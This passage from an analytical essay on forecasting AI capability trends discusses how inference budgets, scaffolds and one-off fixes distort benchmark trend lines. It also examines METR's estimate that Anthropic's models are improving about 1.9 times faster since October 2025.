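If only half of the 0.57 logits is a true effect of spending, models with flat costs would improve by 0.99 logits a year and reach 90% in 2.2 years instead of 3.2. The middle case gives the same delay for a different reason. Running the same models at several budgets would distinguish between these explanations.

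### Room for larger budgets

How much inference configurations grow depends on how much computation is available for running models. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with a new performance index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

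The more tasks agents take on, the less computation is available for each. If the number of tasks stays the same as last year, each task can use 4.6 times as much computation. If the number doubles, the factor is 2.3, and if it also grows 4.6-fold, the budget per task doesn't change. Assuming that extra computation helps as much as extra spending does in the GPQA-Diamond example, the forecasts for these three cases reach 90% in 2.1, 2.5 and 3.2 years, respectively.

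Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Chip supply is also still accelerating. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though these figures include training.

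Budget limits don't constrain a test as cheap as GPQA-Diamond. If a run costs 8 cents, its cost can grow twelvefold a year for several years before it becomes significant to testers. Records on short benchmarks can therefore keep rising with larger budgets long after ordinary users have stopped increasing their own spending. Budgets become a constraint much sooner on long agent tasks, where a single set of runs can cost thousands of dollars.

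Falling prices also help but are easy to count twice. Roodman's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year already includes the effect of better models. A forecaster who has a separate term for model progress should add only the fall in the price of computation.

### One-off gains

A line fitted to scores doesn't distinguish gains from larger inference budgets, which can recur, from gains from fixing a fault, which happen once. If a provider stops cutting off answers, for example, next year's models can't gain from the same fix.

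Suppose nothing changes across three yearly tests except that testers fix a bad scaffold before the third, which raises the score by 0.5 logits. The scores are then 0, 0 and 0.5, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.25 a year. Three years after the last test, the line predicts 1.17, but the score would still be 0.5. A regression can correct for this with a separate term for the repair, starting on the date it was made, which raises the level of the scores without steepening the slope.

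Some configuration changes are hard to classify as either a plain repair or a larger budget. Moving from a bare loop to a scaffold with tools and summaries is probably a one-off gain, though developers may find other improvements of that size later. Liu and Han cite a study that found no significant gain in score across 35 consecutive scaffold releases, which is a reason not to assume that such improvements will arrive steadily.

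Raising the inference budget keeps improving results only up to a point, and training can move that point. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between models that stop benefiting from extra computation beyond the most they used per task in training and models that keep improving. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving compute extrapolation. It is more recent, and Tillman expects developers to strengthen it through better handling of long contexts and teams of agents.

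If that is right, a forecaster can't treat g as a constant. Once the budget exceeds what was used in training, g drops to nearly zero unless the model has compute extrapolation. If it does, the gains continue, and a later generation may gain more per doubling than the one the forecaster measured. Testing the newest models at budgets well above the usual limit would reveal either change early.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

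In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding became important evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so it matters whether the gain came from the models or from their inference configuration.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which places internal and external benchmarks on one scale. METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would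 not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The comparison holds the developer and the measuring scale fixed. METR is also confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but that finding does not cover inference computation. Neither Bot Mutiny nor EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) mentions effort levels, token budgets or scaffolds among its many caveats. Without evidence that these stayed the same, the safest reading is that the 1.9-fold figure describes Anthropic's models as the company tested them.

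Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures. Some of the models that affect the result are also unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

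Drifting configuration could bias the figure either way. Let one unit be a year of AECI progress at the old pace, and let c₁ and c₂ be the yearly contributions of configuration before and after October 2025. The models themselves then sped up by a factor of

(1.9 − c₂) / (1 − c₁)

If configuration contributed 0.3 units a year in the earlier period (an invented figure), the result depends on what it contributed later.

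| Configuration's contribution since October 2025 | Speed-up of the models |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.57 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 |

If configuration kept contributing the same amount as before, model improvement sped up by more than the headline figure. Configuration's contribution would have had to quadruple to explain the whole acceleration. That seems unlikely, but a smaller increase is quite possible and would affect the conclusions people draw.

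*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), for example, treats capability as the product of training computation and algorithmic improvements, with no term for inference. If training computation isn't growing faster, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it. In this simple model, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times, and by more once the easy discoveries run out. With a model speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a factor of about 2 to 3 for researchers, before adjusting for the easy discoveries running out.

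One-off gains also complicate other readings of the graph. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. The jump would be a real improvement in the weights, but forecasters shouldn't expect one every year.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling could be the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. On this view the faster pace may last, but it gives no reason to expect another doubling. Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model since early 2025, so the explanation needs the scale of the training to have changed in late 2025, which outsiders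 can't check. METR's own guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it had access to data that these critics didn't.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included, which is a further reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Poor early configurations could have made the earlier scores too low, in which case the catch-up would be a one-off gain.

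Linking runs could test much of this on public models. Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, before the break, and Opus 4.5 came out in November, after it. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in one scaffold and 36 points higher in another, so the measured change of pace could depend heavily on the scaffold. Running Anthropic's models from 2024 to 2026 in the same two or three scaffolds, over the same range of token budgets, would measure the public models' part of the trend with configuration held constant. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses public models, although according to its full title their capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

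### What the best-funded users can do

A good objection to controlling for configuration at all is that removing the gains from larger budgets and better scaffolds would make some forecasts too low. Someone worried about what a leading laboratory or a government could do with AI next year needs to know how the model would perform in the best configuration they could afford.

The objection is valid for forecasts that leave out the gains from inference configuration, but it doesn't apply to the procedure above, which estimates those gains separately and then adds them back. For a question about the best-funded users, the forecaster should add back the full gains at those users' budgets, including expected growth. The ECI's rule of taking the highest score is a better starting point for such a question than a test at fixed cost.

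Even the highest published score may understate what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough claim that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as the public does. At 0.57 logits per tenfold increase, that would add 2.3 logits, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 91%. This extrapolates a long way from a slope that isn't a causal estimate, and scores on some benchmarks stop improving with extra tokens at far smaller budgets. But on tasks where scores keep improving, a trend in public scores could lag well behind what the companies can already do.

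A single trend line is a poor guide to how the gap between published scores and what is possible inside the laboratories will change. If public testers raise their inference budgets faster than the laboratories do, the line will overstate how fast the best-funded users are advancing, because published scores will be catching up with what the laboratories could already do. The line will understate that progress if the laboratories raise their budgets faster.
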